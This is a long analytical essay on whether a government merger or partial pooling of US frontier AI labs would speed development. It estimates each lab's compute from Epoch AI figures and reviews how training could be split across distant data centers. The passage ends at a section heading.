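Approvals can also delay the release of a finished model. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) recounts that in June, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI at first released its GPT-5.6 models only to organizations the government had vetted. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), pointed out that a lab recovers much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors match it, so each lost week is expensive. Such delays would matter less to a taxpayer-funded program. It could also keep using an unreleased model for its own research, unless the approval rules covered that too.

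### Would scientists serve anyway?

The Manhattan Project is the obvious counterexample to much of this argument. It was secret, military and bureaucratic, yet it recruited many of the best physicists in the world. Some were foreigners, including Enrico Fermi, who was an Italian citizen when his team started up the first nuclear reactor in December 1942. Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left on grounds of conscience, and he did so in late 1944, after learning that Germany had given up on building a bomb. The project's leaders also bent their own rules. General Leslie Groves wanted scientists to know only what their own work required, but Robert Oppenheimer got him to accept open discussion among the scientists at Los Alamos.

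That history shows that talented people will put up with a great deal if they believe in the purpose. Most of the physicists feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. Many researchers who signed letters in February 2026 might see government work differently in a crisis, such as one over Taiwan. jhallard's scenario begins instead with a quarrel over surveillance and autonomous weapons, which is about the worst way for a project to start.

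The Manhattan Project is a weaker precedent on speed. Before it began, hardly anyone in the United States was being paid to build an atomic bomb, so the government had no fast-moving industry to disrupt. Physicists who joined got money and equipment that no university could have given them, but AI researchers at frontier labs already have both.

jhallard himself raises a more serious difficulty for his argument. The labs are trying to automate their own research, and the more they succeed, the less they depend on staff who might walk out. A lab with 200 irreplaceable researchers breaks under pressure. One with 15 executives in charge of largely automated research looks more like a defense contractor, and governments know how to handle executives: they can replace them, investigate them or put people on the board above them. He thinks the likeliest outcome in the long run may be that the government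 simply waits until it can take control without breaking anything. He doesn't know whether the last 50 or so researchers can be automated, and says that nobody inside the labs knows either.

If he is right, the case against a takeover gets weaker every year. Automated researchers don't resign or need visas, and a merger would give them more chips for their experiments, as happens in AI 2027. Bad management and slow approvals would still matter, perhaps more than before, since a week's delay would waste more research.

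### What would settle it

Even a modest slowdown would eventually erase a lead gained through a merger. Suppose a merger puts the program a year ahead, but everything then takes twice as long, as with the retrained model in jhallard's story. The lead is gone after two years. If the program works at three-quarters of the normal speed, the lead lasts four years, which may be long enough for anyone who would order a merger.

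Finding out which is more realistic would require comparing the same kind of work inside and outside government control. Labs that take on classified projects could record how long cleared teams and other teams take to complete similar training runs or retrain similar models. Instead of relying on petitions to gauge departures, labs could also count how many of the people who design and run their largest training runs leave in the year before and the year after the company takes a government contract or the government takes a stake in it.

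The cryptography rules may provide an answer sooner. If they take effect, the labs will need clearances and government review for cryptography research but not for many other fields of mathematics, where they use the same models and much the same staff. If AI cryptography resumed within weeks and kept up with the rest of mathematics, jhallard's fears about bureaucracy would look exaggerated. If it were still stalled a year later, a merger that put all frontier research under similar rules could easily lose more time than it gained.

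## Proposals to pool only part

A government could pool only the work that gains most from extra chips and leave the rest to competing companies. Most people who have proposed this wanted to make AI safer or to keep any one group from controlling it, and they gave speed much less thought.

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson briefly considered speed in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), published by Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for very powerful AI. They expected combined compute to speed up American development, but listed three things that might cancel the gain: a single project would probably be more bureaucratic, fewer projects might produce fewer new ideas, and China might try to slow the project down, for example by blockading Taiwan. They concluded that the net effect was unclear and gave no numerical estimates. China might also merge its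 own projects in response, which would shrink the American lead without slowing American development.

The paper's readers also disagreed. In the EA Forum comments, Xavier O'Rourke guessed that full consolidation would more likely slow progress than speed it up. Hadshar tentatively agreed, but she hadn't thought deeply about how much more compute a merged project would have, and said she might change her mind if it were a lot more. Berg and Ho's later estimate of four to five times is the kind of figure she lacked. On LessWrong, one reader predicted a massive slowdown, while another guessed that centralization would bring powerful AI sooner.

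Hadshar and Davidson thought a single project would probably be bad overall, mainly because it would give too much power to too few people, and their view had little to do with speed.

### One base model for everyone

Developers train a model in two main stages. In pre-training, they feed it huge amounts of varied data to give it broad knowledge (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). In post-training, they refine the model, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and penalizes bad ones. Post-training also includes fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular use.

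Hadshar and Davidson suggest that a central project could do only pre-training and safety tests. It would then have to share models close to its best with several companies, which would fine-tune them and sell access. In a more detailed version, set out in a comment in the LessWrong discussion, only this project could increase the effective compute used in pre-training, and more than five companies would adapt its models, build products and compete for customers.

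The comment's design is mainly meant to keep the project from becoming too powerful. The project couldn't charge monopoly prices or use its profits for lobbying, and it would face no pressure from Western rivals to cut corners on safety. The design would also avoid some of the losses jhallard fears, because companies would keep their customers, most of their staff and a reason to work hard. But the project would still need the people who know how to run a very large pre-training job, and they may be among the hardest to replace.

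Pooling only the chips used for pre-training would almost certainly produce a larger run. Each lab now pre-trains its own base model, so several labs use chips for much the same job. Combining those jobs would give one base model far more compute, even if every lab kept the chips it uses to serve customers.

Paying for the next run might be harder. Another LessWrong commenter argued that a single project could develop AI faster by charging monopoly prices and, as the only employer, paying researchers less. A project that can't sell directly to the public would lose the advantage of monopoly prices, and would have to charge the companies for its models or rely on taxpayers.

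The design has one large exception, which would let the project do whatever post-training it needed to make AI agents for its own research. If such agents come to do most AI research, as they do in AI 2027, this exception would cover some of the most valuable post-training. It would help the project move quickly, but would also make it much more powerful than a supplier of unfinished models.

### First call on new chips

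A partnership could also build up its compute gradually by buying new chips before anyone else can. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) proposes a partnership between the US government, the leading Western AI companies, and US allies including Taiwan and the Netherlands, where ASML makes essential chipmaking machines.

The partners would start with a pilot. Customers would already have ordered the current generation of chips, so the partnership would commit to buying the next one, build a cluster and train a frontier model. If that went well, it would repeat this with a newer generation, probably every year or two. Chipmakers would only later give the partnership preference over other buyers, or perhaps sell their best chips only to it for a time. Belfield wouldn't forbid companies from doing frontier runs. They could join the partnership, train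 smaller models on older chips, or get a license to fine-tune the partnership's models.

Pooling only part of the compute avoids the shock of seizing it all. Companies would keep their existing data centers and could profit from the partnership, which Belfield thinks would win their active cooperation and might prevent long lawsuits. It would also keep allies involved. If the United States tried to act alone, they could slow it down by withholding supplies, although Belfield doubts that the East Asian allies could risk losing American military protection.

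The pilot would do little to increase the size of the largest run, because the companies would still be buying most of the chips. Exclusive sales to the partnership could change that quickly. If the world's stock of AI compute tripled during a year of exclusive sales, as it did in 2025, the partnership would end the year with two-thirds of the total without taking over any data centers. The companies would have to serve a growing number of customers with almost no new chips. But exclusive sales would come only after at least two rounds of building, so the larger run might be several years away.

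Belfield thought the largest runs would soon be too expensive for nearly everyone, so governments and companies might have to share the cost. That argument was stronger in 2024 than it is now, because private investment has grown so much since. He did not claim that the partnership would be faster than the companies.

He compares private, national and allied projects on seven qualities, including legitimacy, safety and security, but not speed. The allied project comes first on five and last on feasibility. He concedes that it would be more bureaucratic than a market and might impose a single approach to pre-training on everyone. Strict security would also hurt recruitment and slow research. His closest precedent is the F-35 fighter program, led by one contractor with many partners. He admits that the program is notorious for running late and over budget.

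### A project modeled on Intelsat

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project modeled on Intelsat, the organization that the United States and other countries set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. The project's founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and a few countries that matter to the chip industry, such as the Netherlands and Japan. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as which lab to hire or when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

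The members would pool money and chip supplies and give up the right to do large runs separately. Anyone in a member country would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP. That is only about two and a half times the compute used in Grok 3's run, though the project could change the limit. One or more existing companies would develop the project's models under contract. Companies could compete for that contract and with whatever they build below the limit, but the plan doesn't guarantee them a right to adapt and sell the project's models.

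The project would hire an existing lab, so it wouldn't have to merge several teams into a new one. The plan's author also expects an international project to attract researchers who would hesitate to work for one government, and to make them more willing to accept strict security.

Of the three designs, this one is the most explicit about making runs larger. The project would pay for runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise carry out. If runs grow fourfold a year, a run three times larger would come about ten months early, and one ten times larger about 20 months early. But these multiples are goals, and the author doesn't calculate how many chips the members could supply. The author also warns that the largest run may cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade even without the project, so a run ten times larger could be politically impossible to pay for by then,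 which is a reason to start soon. Governments could help by promising chipmakers large future orders and speeding up permits and the building of power plants.

The author accepts that this would accelerate AI, but would gladly give up some time in exchange for more control. The project is supposed to get far enough ahead that it can slow down later without being overtaken. Several of its safeguards could also slow it down by accident. Half of its compute would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country could shut down its data centers. A dispute over which lab to hire could hold up everything else.

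Both the allied partnership and the Intelsat plan depend heavily on new chips, so a blockade of Taiwan would hurt them more than it would hurt a project that took over existing data centers.

### Where does the shared work end?

The single pre-training project depends on a clear boundary between pre-training and everything after it, and the allied partnership's fine-tuning licenses need a similar one. The boundary mattered less when pre-training used nearly all the compute. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months its gains came from post-training alone. A project that only pre-trained models would have contributed very little to those gains.

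Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won’t* explains that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 because post-training was giving better returns. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI has since fixed its problems with pre-training and can scale up both pre-training and post-training.

The share of compute that companies would need for their part of the work could vary widely. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) describes a pipeline for open models in which reinforcement learning took 17% of the total compute, excluding some data generation, and the researchers expect that share to rise. In a much more extreme case, Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, a base model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. A Cursor executive quoted in eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026)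 said that only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model went into that base, with the rest going into Cursor's own training.

The gain from partial pooling depends heavily on how much compute goes to post-training. Suppose five equal labs each have 100 units of compute for training and use 17 of them for post-training. If they pool the rest, the shared base model gets 5 × 83 = 415 units. Each lab then adds its own 17, for a total of 432, more than four times what it had alone. If post-training takes 75 of the 100 units, as with Composer 2, the total is 5 × 25 + 75 = 200, only twice as much. A complete merger would allow 500 in both cases. With training runs growing fourfold a year, partial pooling saves a little over a year in the first case and six months in the second.

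Frontier labs are probably somewhere in between and may be moving toward the second case. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how to divide a fixed amount of compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning. They pre-trained small models on human chess games, then used reinforcement learning to teach them to solve chess puzzles. For the smallest model in this comparison, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew.

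They also found that models with more pre-training improved faster during reinforcement learning and scored higher after the same amount of it. A larger model trained on mathematics showed the same pattern. A better shared base could therefore help every company that adapted it. But these models are tiny by frontier standards, and the best split between pre-training and reinforcement learning could be quite different for a frontier lab.

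Post-training a larger base model can also take more compute, because each trial means running a larger model. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI would have run short of time and compute for experiments if it had tried to scale up post-training on a model with as much pre-training as GPT-4.5. Companies that received a very large shared base model might have the same problem, unless the project also gave them smaller versions or left them more chips, which would shrink the pool.

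The line would also be hard to enforce. If companies can't increase pre-training, they can still compete by doing more reinforcement learning, so the race the design is supposed to stop would partly move there. Some of their work might look just like pre-training. For example, before Cursor began reinforcement learning on Kimi K2.5, it continued the model's pre-training on a large amount of code. Regulators would have to decide whether such work counts as adapting a model or making a new one.

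Cursor has since announced, in its post on *Composer 2.5* (which uses the same Kimi base), that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. Putting all pre-training in a single project would mean forbidding this and losing a new competitor that started by adapting another company's model.

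## How much larger the pooled stock would be

Merging the five frontier labs would give one program at most five times the compute of the largest lab, and only if all five had equal amounts. Some labs have far more than others, so the actual multiple is smaller. At the end of 2025 it was probably about three and a half, somewhat less than the four to five that Berg and Ho assume.

### Counting each lab's chips

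Epoch AI published tentative estimates of labs' chips at the end of 2025 in May 2026, and more careful ones in September in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Both sets count the chips a lab uses for research, training and customers, whoever owns them. The figures below are in millions of H100-equivalents. In May, Epoch AI gave only rough shares for two labs, with slightly under half of Google's chips going to DeepMind and about half of Meta's to its AI lab. The table applies those shares to the chips each company probably had running.

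| Lab | May estimate | September estimate | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Power capacity it disclosed |
| Google DeepMind | just under 2 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Chip sales and a guess at its share |
| Anthropic | 1 or more | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | OpenAI's estimate of its power capacity |
| Meta's AI lab | about 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Chip sales and a guess at its share |
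| xAI | 0.6–0.7 | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Known data centers |
| All five | about 6 | 6.13 | | |
| Total divided by the largest | about 3.2 | 3.5 | | |

OpenAI is the only one of the five to have published its power capacity year by year. It had 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert power capacity into a number of chips. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment. Nvidia's newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but is 2.5 times as fast. If OpenAI used the two in roughly the proportions in which Nvidia sold them, each megawatt supported about 945 H100-equivalents, and 1.9 GW supported about 1.8 million. Epoch AI's full model, which also allows for older chips and errors in the disclosure, gives 1.74 million.

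OpenAI's cloud spending implies nearly the same number. It reportedly spent $16.3 billion in 2025, from which Epoch AI estimates that it was renting about 1.64 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. The main uncertainty is whether the 1.9 GW includes cooling and other building needs as well as the computing equipment. Epoch AI gives a 10% chance that it does, in which case OpenAI had noticeably fewer chips.

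The estimate for xAI, which SpaceX has since acquired, is the most reliable. Its two data centers near Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, held about 554,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and xAI probably rented tens of thousands more.

The figure for Anthropic is less certain, because it comes from a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW. OpenAI had an interest in understating its rival's capacity. But Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was $6.8 billion, just over 40% of OpenAI's, which would suggest that the memo's figure was too high. Epoch AI thinks the bill may have been low because Anthropic's spending rose late in the year or its chips were cheaper. Amazon had also installed between 500,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents for Anthropic at two campuses, and Anthropic rented many more chips elsewhere, so a total above one million is plausible.

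For Google and Meta, Epoch AI starts with chip sales. Google had bought about 5 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but installing them takes months, so perhaps 3.4 million were running. Google has said that about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's work and models used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the rest, or 46% overall (1.58 million H100-equivalents). Meta had about 1.7 million running. In a split it calls "vibe-sy", Epoch AI assigns roughly half of these to Meta's AI lab and the rest to the systems that choose posts and advertisements.

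The multiple is less uncertain than the estimates behind it. Changing one lab's estimate at a time to either end of its range keeps the multiple between 2.8 and 3.9. It is lowest if DeepMind had 2.55 million, because DeepMind would then be the largest lab, and pooling would add proportionally less to a larger stock. The multiple could reach 4.2 if Anthropic and Meta were both at the top of their ranges. Under the assumptions behind Berg and Ho's one-year claim, a multiple of 3.5 would bring larger training runs about 11 months sooner, and a multiple of 2.8 about nine months sooner.

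### What would it take to get ten times as much?

Even if a government had taken over every AI chip running in the world at the end of 2025, it would have had less than ten times OpenAI's compute. Ten times would have been 17.4 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running worldwide, or about 12 million if chips take six months to install instead of three.

An American program could reach only some of them. As Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, report, the United States hosted around 75% of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025. That gives the following rough sizes for wider and wider pools:

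| What the program takes over | Millions of H100-equivalents | Multiple of OpenAI's compute |
|---|---|---|
| The five labs' chips | 6.1 | 3.5 |
| Those, plus all of Google's and Meta's other running chips | 8.1–8.8 | about 5 |
| All AI chips running in the United States | 9–12 | 5–7 |
| All AI chips running in the world | 12–16 | 7–9 |

Berg and Ho's multiple therefore looks reasonable, or even a little low, for a merger of the whole country's compute. It is too high for a merger of the labs alone, which is what most people seem to mean by nationalizing AI.

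The labs used only about 40% of the world's running AI compute, or half if installation is slow. The other chips serve cloud customers, run models from smaller developers, generate images and video, and support research in biology and robotics. Meta uses them to help sell more than $200 billion of advertising a year. A program that wanted much more than three or four times OpenAI's compute would have to take chips from companies that have nothing to do with frontier AI, and those companies would probably resist more strongly than the labs would.

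The program could buy new chips instead. To reach 17.4 million, the merged labs would need another 11 million H100-equivalents, which is most of what chipmakers sold worldwide in 2025. Production has grown quickly since then. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in chips it makes with Google, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

But the labs are also buying new chips. A lab whose compute grows fourfold a year has ten times as much after 20 months without merging with anyone. New chips would raise the multiple only if the program got them and the labs didn't, as in the exclusive sales Belfield suggests.

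### Chips that belong to one company and work for another

Adding the chips some companies use to the chips others own gives a multiple that is much too high. The chips that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI use and the chips that Google and Meta have bought total 10.8 million, or 6.2 times the number OpenAI uses. That total includes chips that were still waiting to be installed and chips used to choose advertisements. It also counts some chips twice, because Anthropic rents part of its compute from Google.

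Adding the other cloud companies would make this worse. OpenAI and Anthropic own hardly any of the chips they use, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains. OpenAI has rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Adding Microsoft's chips to OpenAI's would therefore count many of the same machines twice. The estimates in the first table avoid this double counting by assigning each chip to the lab that uses it.

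Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on chips that could equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's stock. Epoch AI leaves these chips out, partly because OpenAI probably can't switch them to research. A government might be able to, in which case they would belong in the pool but not in OpenAI's total, and the multiple would rise from 3.5 to almost 3.8.

Who owns the chips also affects who would have to obey an order to pool compute. If the government merged OpenAI and Anthropic but left out the cloud companies, it would get the two labs' rental contracts and very few chips.

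### Anthropic rents Colossus 1

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 from SpaceX. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company was struggling to find enough compute because revenue and usage had been growing at a rate of 80 times a year, when it had planned for ten. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reports that the deal gave Anthropic more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and over 300 megawatts within a month, while xAI carried on at Colossus 2. Colossus 1 is equivalent to about 280,000 H100s.

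Anthropic also got part of Colossus 2. It agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can end the arrangement with 90 days' notice (SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison, 2026). By October, Anthropic and SpaceX had signed further deals worth up to $120.5 billion in all through 2029, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Google arranged to rent about 280,000 more H100-equivalents from SpaceX for $920 million a month, starting in October.

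This looks a lot like pooling, but no government was involved. The lab with the least compute of the five gave up one of its two main data centers to a lab that had more customers than it could serve. In the AI 2027 scenario, the White House plans to use the Defense Production Act to make this kind of transfer. If the market already moves chips to the labs that can use them best, a merger would add less.

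The rental didn't change the total. It wouldn't have changed the multiple either if it had happened at the end of 2025, because OpenAI would still have been the largest lab. If OpenAI had rented Colossus 1 instead, its compute would have risen to about 2 million H100-equivalents and the multiple would have fallen to 3.0.

The rental also creates a new risk of double-counting chips. By mid-2026 SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents at the two sites, but Epoch AI thinks only about 1.1 million were available to xAI. Adding SpaceX's full total to Anthropic's would count Colossus 1 twice.

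### As the largest lab grows, a merger adds less

The multiple is one divided by the largest lab's share of the pool. OpenAI had 28% of the five labs' compute at the end of 2025, which gives 3.5. If its share rose to 40%, the multiple would be 2.5, and at 50%, a merger would only double its compute.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute has been growing faster than the industry's. OpenAI's roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's tripled. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while total compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. Because compute is also getting cheaper, the two labs' stocks are probably growing faster than their spending. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than its reported cloud bill for all of 2025.

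OpenAI and Anthropic have both made very large commitments for later years. In July OpenAI told investors to expect a compute bill of $856 billion, up from $600 billion in February, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). In August it leased a 10 GW campus, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026). *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, had reached $900.9 billion by November. Only $70.7 billion of this falls due in the year from September 30.

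These sums don't show how many chips either lab has now. SpaceX did report its capacity, which was 1.7 GW at the end of September (EconoTimes, *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand*, 2026). That is nearly as much as OpenAI had nine months earlier, though SpaceX rents out a good part of it.

No one has published estimates for all five labs at the end of 2026, so this projection is rough. Suppose that OpenAI and Anthropic quadruple their compute during the year, DeepMind and Meta triple theirs, and xAI doubles what it has left after renting some out. OpenAI would have about 7 million H100-equivalents and the five together nearly 21 million, so the multiple would fall to about 3.0. If Anthropic caught up with OpenAI, the multiple would be about 3.3, because pooling gains more when the second lab has more compute to contribute.

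The multiple could fall much further in the longer run. Epoch AI gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total. Their share reaches 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. If they split that 80% evenly, pooling every AI chip in the world would give only two and a half times what each lab had. Epoch AI doesn't offer this as a forecast, and it doubts that the labs can keep growing that fast once they use most of the world's chips.

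Others expect less concentration, at least in the next year or so. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that the two or three largest developers will each hold 15% to 20% of the world's AI compute by December 2027. If the United States still hosted 75% of the world's total, a nationwide pool would then be roughly four to five times as large as the largest lab's stock. Merging only the labs' compute would again give a smaller pool.

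### The figures that are missing

OpenAI and Anthropic could settle most of this by publishing the power of their computing equipment, excluding cooling, and the types of chips they use, all for the same date. The estimate for xAI has a narrow range largely because of SpaceX's disclosures to investors. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares in November 2026, and could disclose the same information.

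The cloud companies would have to say which labs use which of their data centers, and how much of each, because outsiders can't easily work this out. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes a project that uses satellite images and permits to track 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, but satellite images don't show who is renting the machines. The companies would also need to separate chips in the United States from chips abroad, which an American order might not reach.

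Meta could say how much of its compute goes to its AI lab and how much to its feeds and advertising. DeepMind's share of Google's compute would be the most useful number, because it affects both the size of the pool and which lab is the largest. That share could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds.

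## Joining rival data centers and chips in one run

On paper, merging the five labs would give one program about three and a half times OpenAI's compute. To use all of it in one final run, the program would have to train a single model on chips from at least three designers, in data centers that may be thousands of kilometers apart. Distance is the easier problem, because engineers have already trained models across distant sites with little loss of speed. No lab seems to have reported a large run that combines Nvidia's chips with Google's or Amazon's.

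### How thousands of chips train one model

An AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, arranged in layers. In each training step, the chips run a batch of data through the model, calculate how to change each parameter to reduce the model's errors, and update the parameters. The results of that calculation are called gradients. No single chip has enough memory or speed for this, so engineers split the work across chips, usually in several ways at once.

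In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The groups then average their gradients, so every copy makes the same update. Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside each layer among several chips, which have to exchange results at every layer. Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a few consecutive layers. Each group passes its output to the next and sits idle when its next input hasn't arrived.

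Tensor parallelism needs such fast links that engineers usually keep it among chips very close together. Data parallelism and pipeline parallelism can both work between data centers. Chen, Kubicek and colleagues (2025), in *CrossPipe*, generally prefer pipeline parallelism because neighboring groups exchange less data than they would by sharing gradients for the whole model. Their software reorders the work to fill idle time, which cut training time by up to 33.6% compared with standard pipeline schedules. They assume only a few data centers, perhaps four at most.

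Ordinary training also runs in lockstep, so no chip can start the next step until all of them have finished the current one. Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024), in *Multi-Datacenter Training*, explain that one chip running 10% slower than the rest slows the entire run by 10%. They describe a run at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in which utilization fell from 40% to 30% as individual chips slowed down. Engineers found and removed the slow chips, then restarted from a saved copy of the model. A single failed chip can also send 100,000 others back to the last saved copy.

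This is why labs prefer identical chips. They can give slower chips a smaller share of each batch, but then they have to know how fast each chip runs that particular job, and that speed can change during the run.

### Twenty-three sites and 4,800 kilometers of fiber

Epoch AI assessed the drawbacks of spreading a 10 GW training run across distant sites. Its design puts data centers beside 23 gas power plants with spare capacity, spread from Illinois to Pennsylvania and Georgia, and connects them in a ring with 4,800 kilometers of optical fiber. The sites use data parallelism, so each one processes part of every batch and then exchanges gradients with the others.

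The model in this design has 72 trillion parameters and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. Larger batches mean fewer exchanges, but beyond a certain size they add little to the quality of each update. For this much data, Epoch AI puts that size at about 1.1 billion tokens, which gives

2,000 trillion tokens ÷ 1.1 billion tokens per batch ≈ 1.8 million steps.

To finish in 100 days, the chips have to complete a step about every 5 seconds. The exchange can take at most about 250 milliseconds if it is to add no more than 5% to the time per step.

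Light in the fiber needs 24 milliseconds to cover 4,800 kilometers, but sending the data takes up most of a gradient exchange. At 16 bits per parameter, the gradients come to about 1.15 petabits (1.15 million billion bits). Links that carry 6 petabits per second (Pbps) can send this in about 190 milliseconds, so the whole exchange takes around 220 milliseconds.

That bandwidth is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a major transatlantic cable. Laying the fiber would cost about $290 million and the switches about $120 million, which together would add less than 1% to a construction bill of about $90 billion. The servers would cost another $150 billion.

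These figures suggest that distance would hardly slow a merged program. Doubling the length of the ring would add only 24 milliseconds to each exchange, which would still just fit within the limit. Bandwidth matters far more, because over links with MAREA's capacity each exchange would take nearly 6 seconds, longer than the step itself. The run would then take more than twice as long unless the sites could send data while still calculating.

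The design assumes purpose-built links and the same Nvidia server at every site, and a government that took over rival labs' data centers would have neither. Epoch AI expects permits for cables across state lines to be complicated. The program might also need new switches. Nvidia, which sells an alternative, says ordinary Ethernet switches with small buffers can't handle long-distance links.

Experiments support training one model across distant data centers, though at a much smaller scale. In 2025 Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion parameters on 3,072 of its chips, first in one data center in Chicago and then with half the chips in Chicago and half in Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometers away. A signal's round trip took 21 milliseconds. To reduce traffic between the cities, the chips in each data center combined their gradients before the two sites exchanged them. Chip utilization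 fell only from 51% to 49%, so the split run kept over 96% of the single-site speed.

Both data centers belonged to Oracle's cloud and used chips from one maker, and Epoch AI's design would have over a thousand times as many chips. The larger labs also have some practice at training across sites. According to Epoch AI, Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several data center buildings close to one another, and in 2024 Patel and colleagues reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were all preparing to train across several campuses. But each lab was preparing to connect its own sites and had no reason to lay cable to a rival's.

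### Training without lockstep

In April 2026 Google DeepMind published a method that might make special cables unnecessary. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* builds on an earlier method, DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication"). The new method divides the chips into groups called learners, each with a full copy of the model and its own share of the data. Each learner trains for many steps without waiting for the others.

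Suppose a learner starts from a shared version of the model, Θ, and after some steps has its own version, θ. The difference, Θ − θ, is a summary of everything those steps changed. A central program called the syncer collects these differences from the learners and combines them, in the simplest version as a weighted average:

Δ = sum of w × (Θ − θ) ÷ sum of w.

It then uses Δ to update the shared version and sends the result back. The weight w depends on how much data a learner has processed since its last update:

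w = tokens processed × (tokens processed ÷ steps taken).

A slow learner therefore counts for less. For most of the model, the researchers average the sizes and directions of the learners' changes separately. The changes point in almost unrelated directions, so a plain average would shrink as the number of learners grew.

The learners also never send the whole model at once. In the experiments, the researchers divided it into 24 fragments and synchronized one at each step in the background, so the links carried a small, steady flow of data. The syncer can go ahead once a single learner has reported, but it waits briefly for more if there is spare time. A learner that breaks down misses some updates and catches up later, while the rest carry on.

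*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports training a model with 12 billion parameters using eight learners in four regions of the United States. The links between regions carried only 2–5 gigabits per second, about a millionth of what Epoch AI's design requires. Training was about as fast as with all eight learners in one data center, and more than 20 times faster than conventional training over the same links. The researchers concede that the comparison with conventional training is a bit contrived, since anyone planning such training across regions would have arranged more bandwidth.

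Models trained this way were nearly as good as conventionally trained ones. Douillard gives an average accuracy of 64.1%, against 64.4% for conventional training. These scores appear to come from a 5-billion-parameter model, because the team reported only speed for the 12-billion-parameter run. The largest models the team compared for quality had 9 billion parameters, and there too the two methods did about equally well.

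If the bandwidth requirement grew in proportion to model size, the 72-trillion-parameter model in Epoch AI's design would need 12–30 terabits per second. One pair of fibers in that design carries about 51, so a merged program might then be able to use existing cables. This is a very long extrapolation from one test to a model 6,000 times as large.

The method could also help with breakdowns, which become more frequent as a program pools more chips. If each chip fails once a year, a run on 1.2 million chips has a failure about every 26 seconds. In the team's simulation, conventional training spent 58% of its time on useful work, even when it could drop broken chips and continue, compared with 88% for training with eight learners.

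New learners can join partway through a run, which would suit a government taking over data centers one at a time. In a test on a small model, quadrupling the number of learners for half of the work cut the run time to 62% of what it would have been, compared with 80% for conventional training.

None of this has been done near frontier scale. The 5-billion-parameter model took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP to train, by the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, which is about 13,000 times less than Grok 3. The team used on the order of a thousand real chips.

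Earlier versions of DiLoCo also wasted a lot of compute. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) cites research in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. The 2026 results are better, especially for long runs. A 2-billion-parameter model scored slightly below its conventional counterpart after 26 billion tokens and slightly above it after 1.3 trillion, which is encouraging for very large runs because they train on far more data. However, quality fell slightly with 16 learners.

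The team also mixed two generations of Google's own chips (TPUs) in one run. The slowest learners were 18% behind the fastest, and the researchers deliberately added another 10% of variation. When the syncer waited for every learner, the chips did useful work 84% of the time. The new method raised this to 100%, and the model scored about the same. Without the brief wait, the average score on image tasks dropped from 37.0 to 25.7. The experiment shows that learners can run at different speeds, but all of them used Google's software and hardware.

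### Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips

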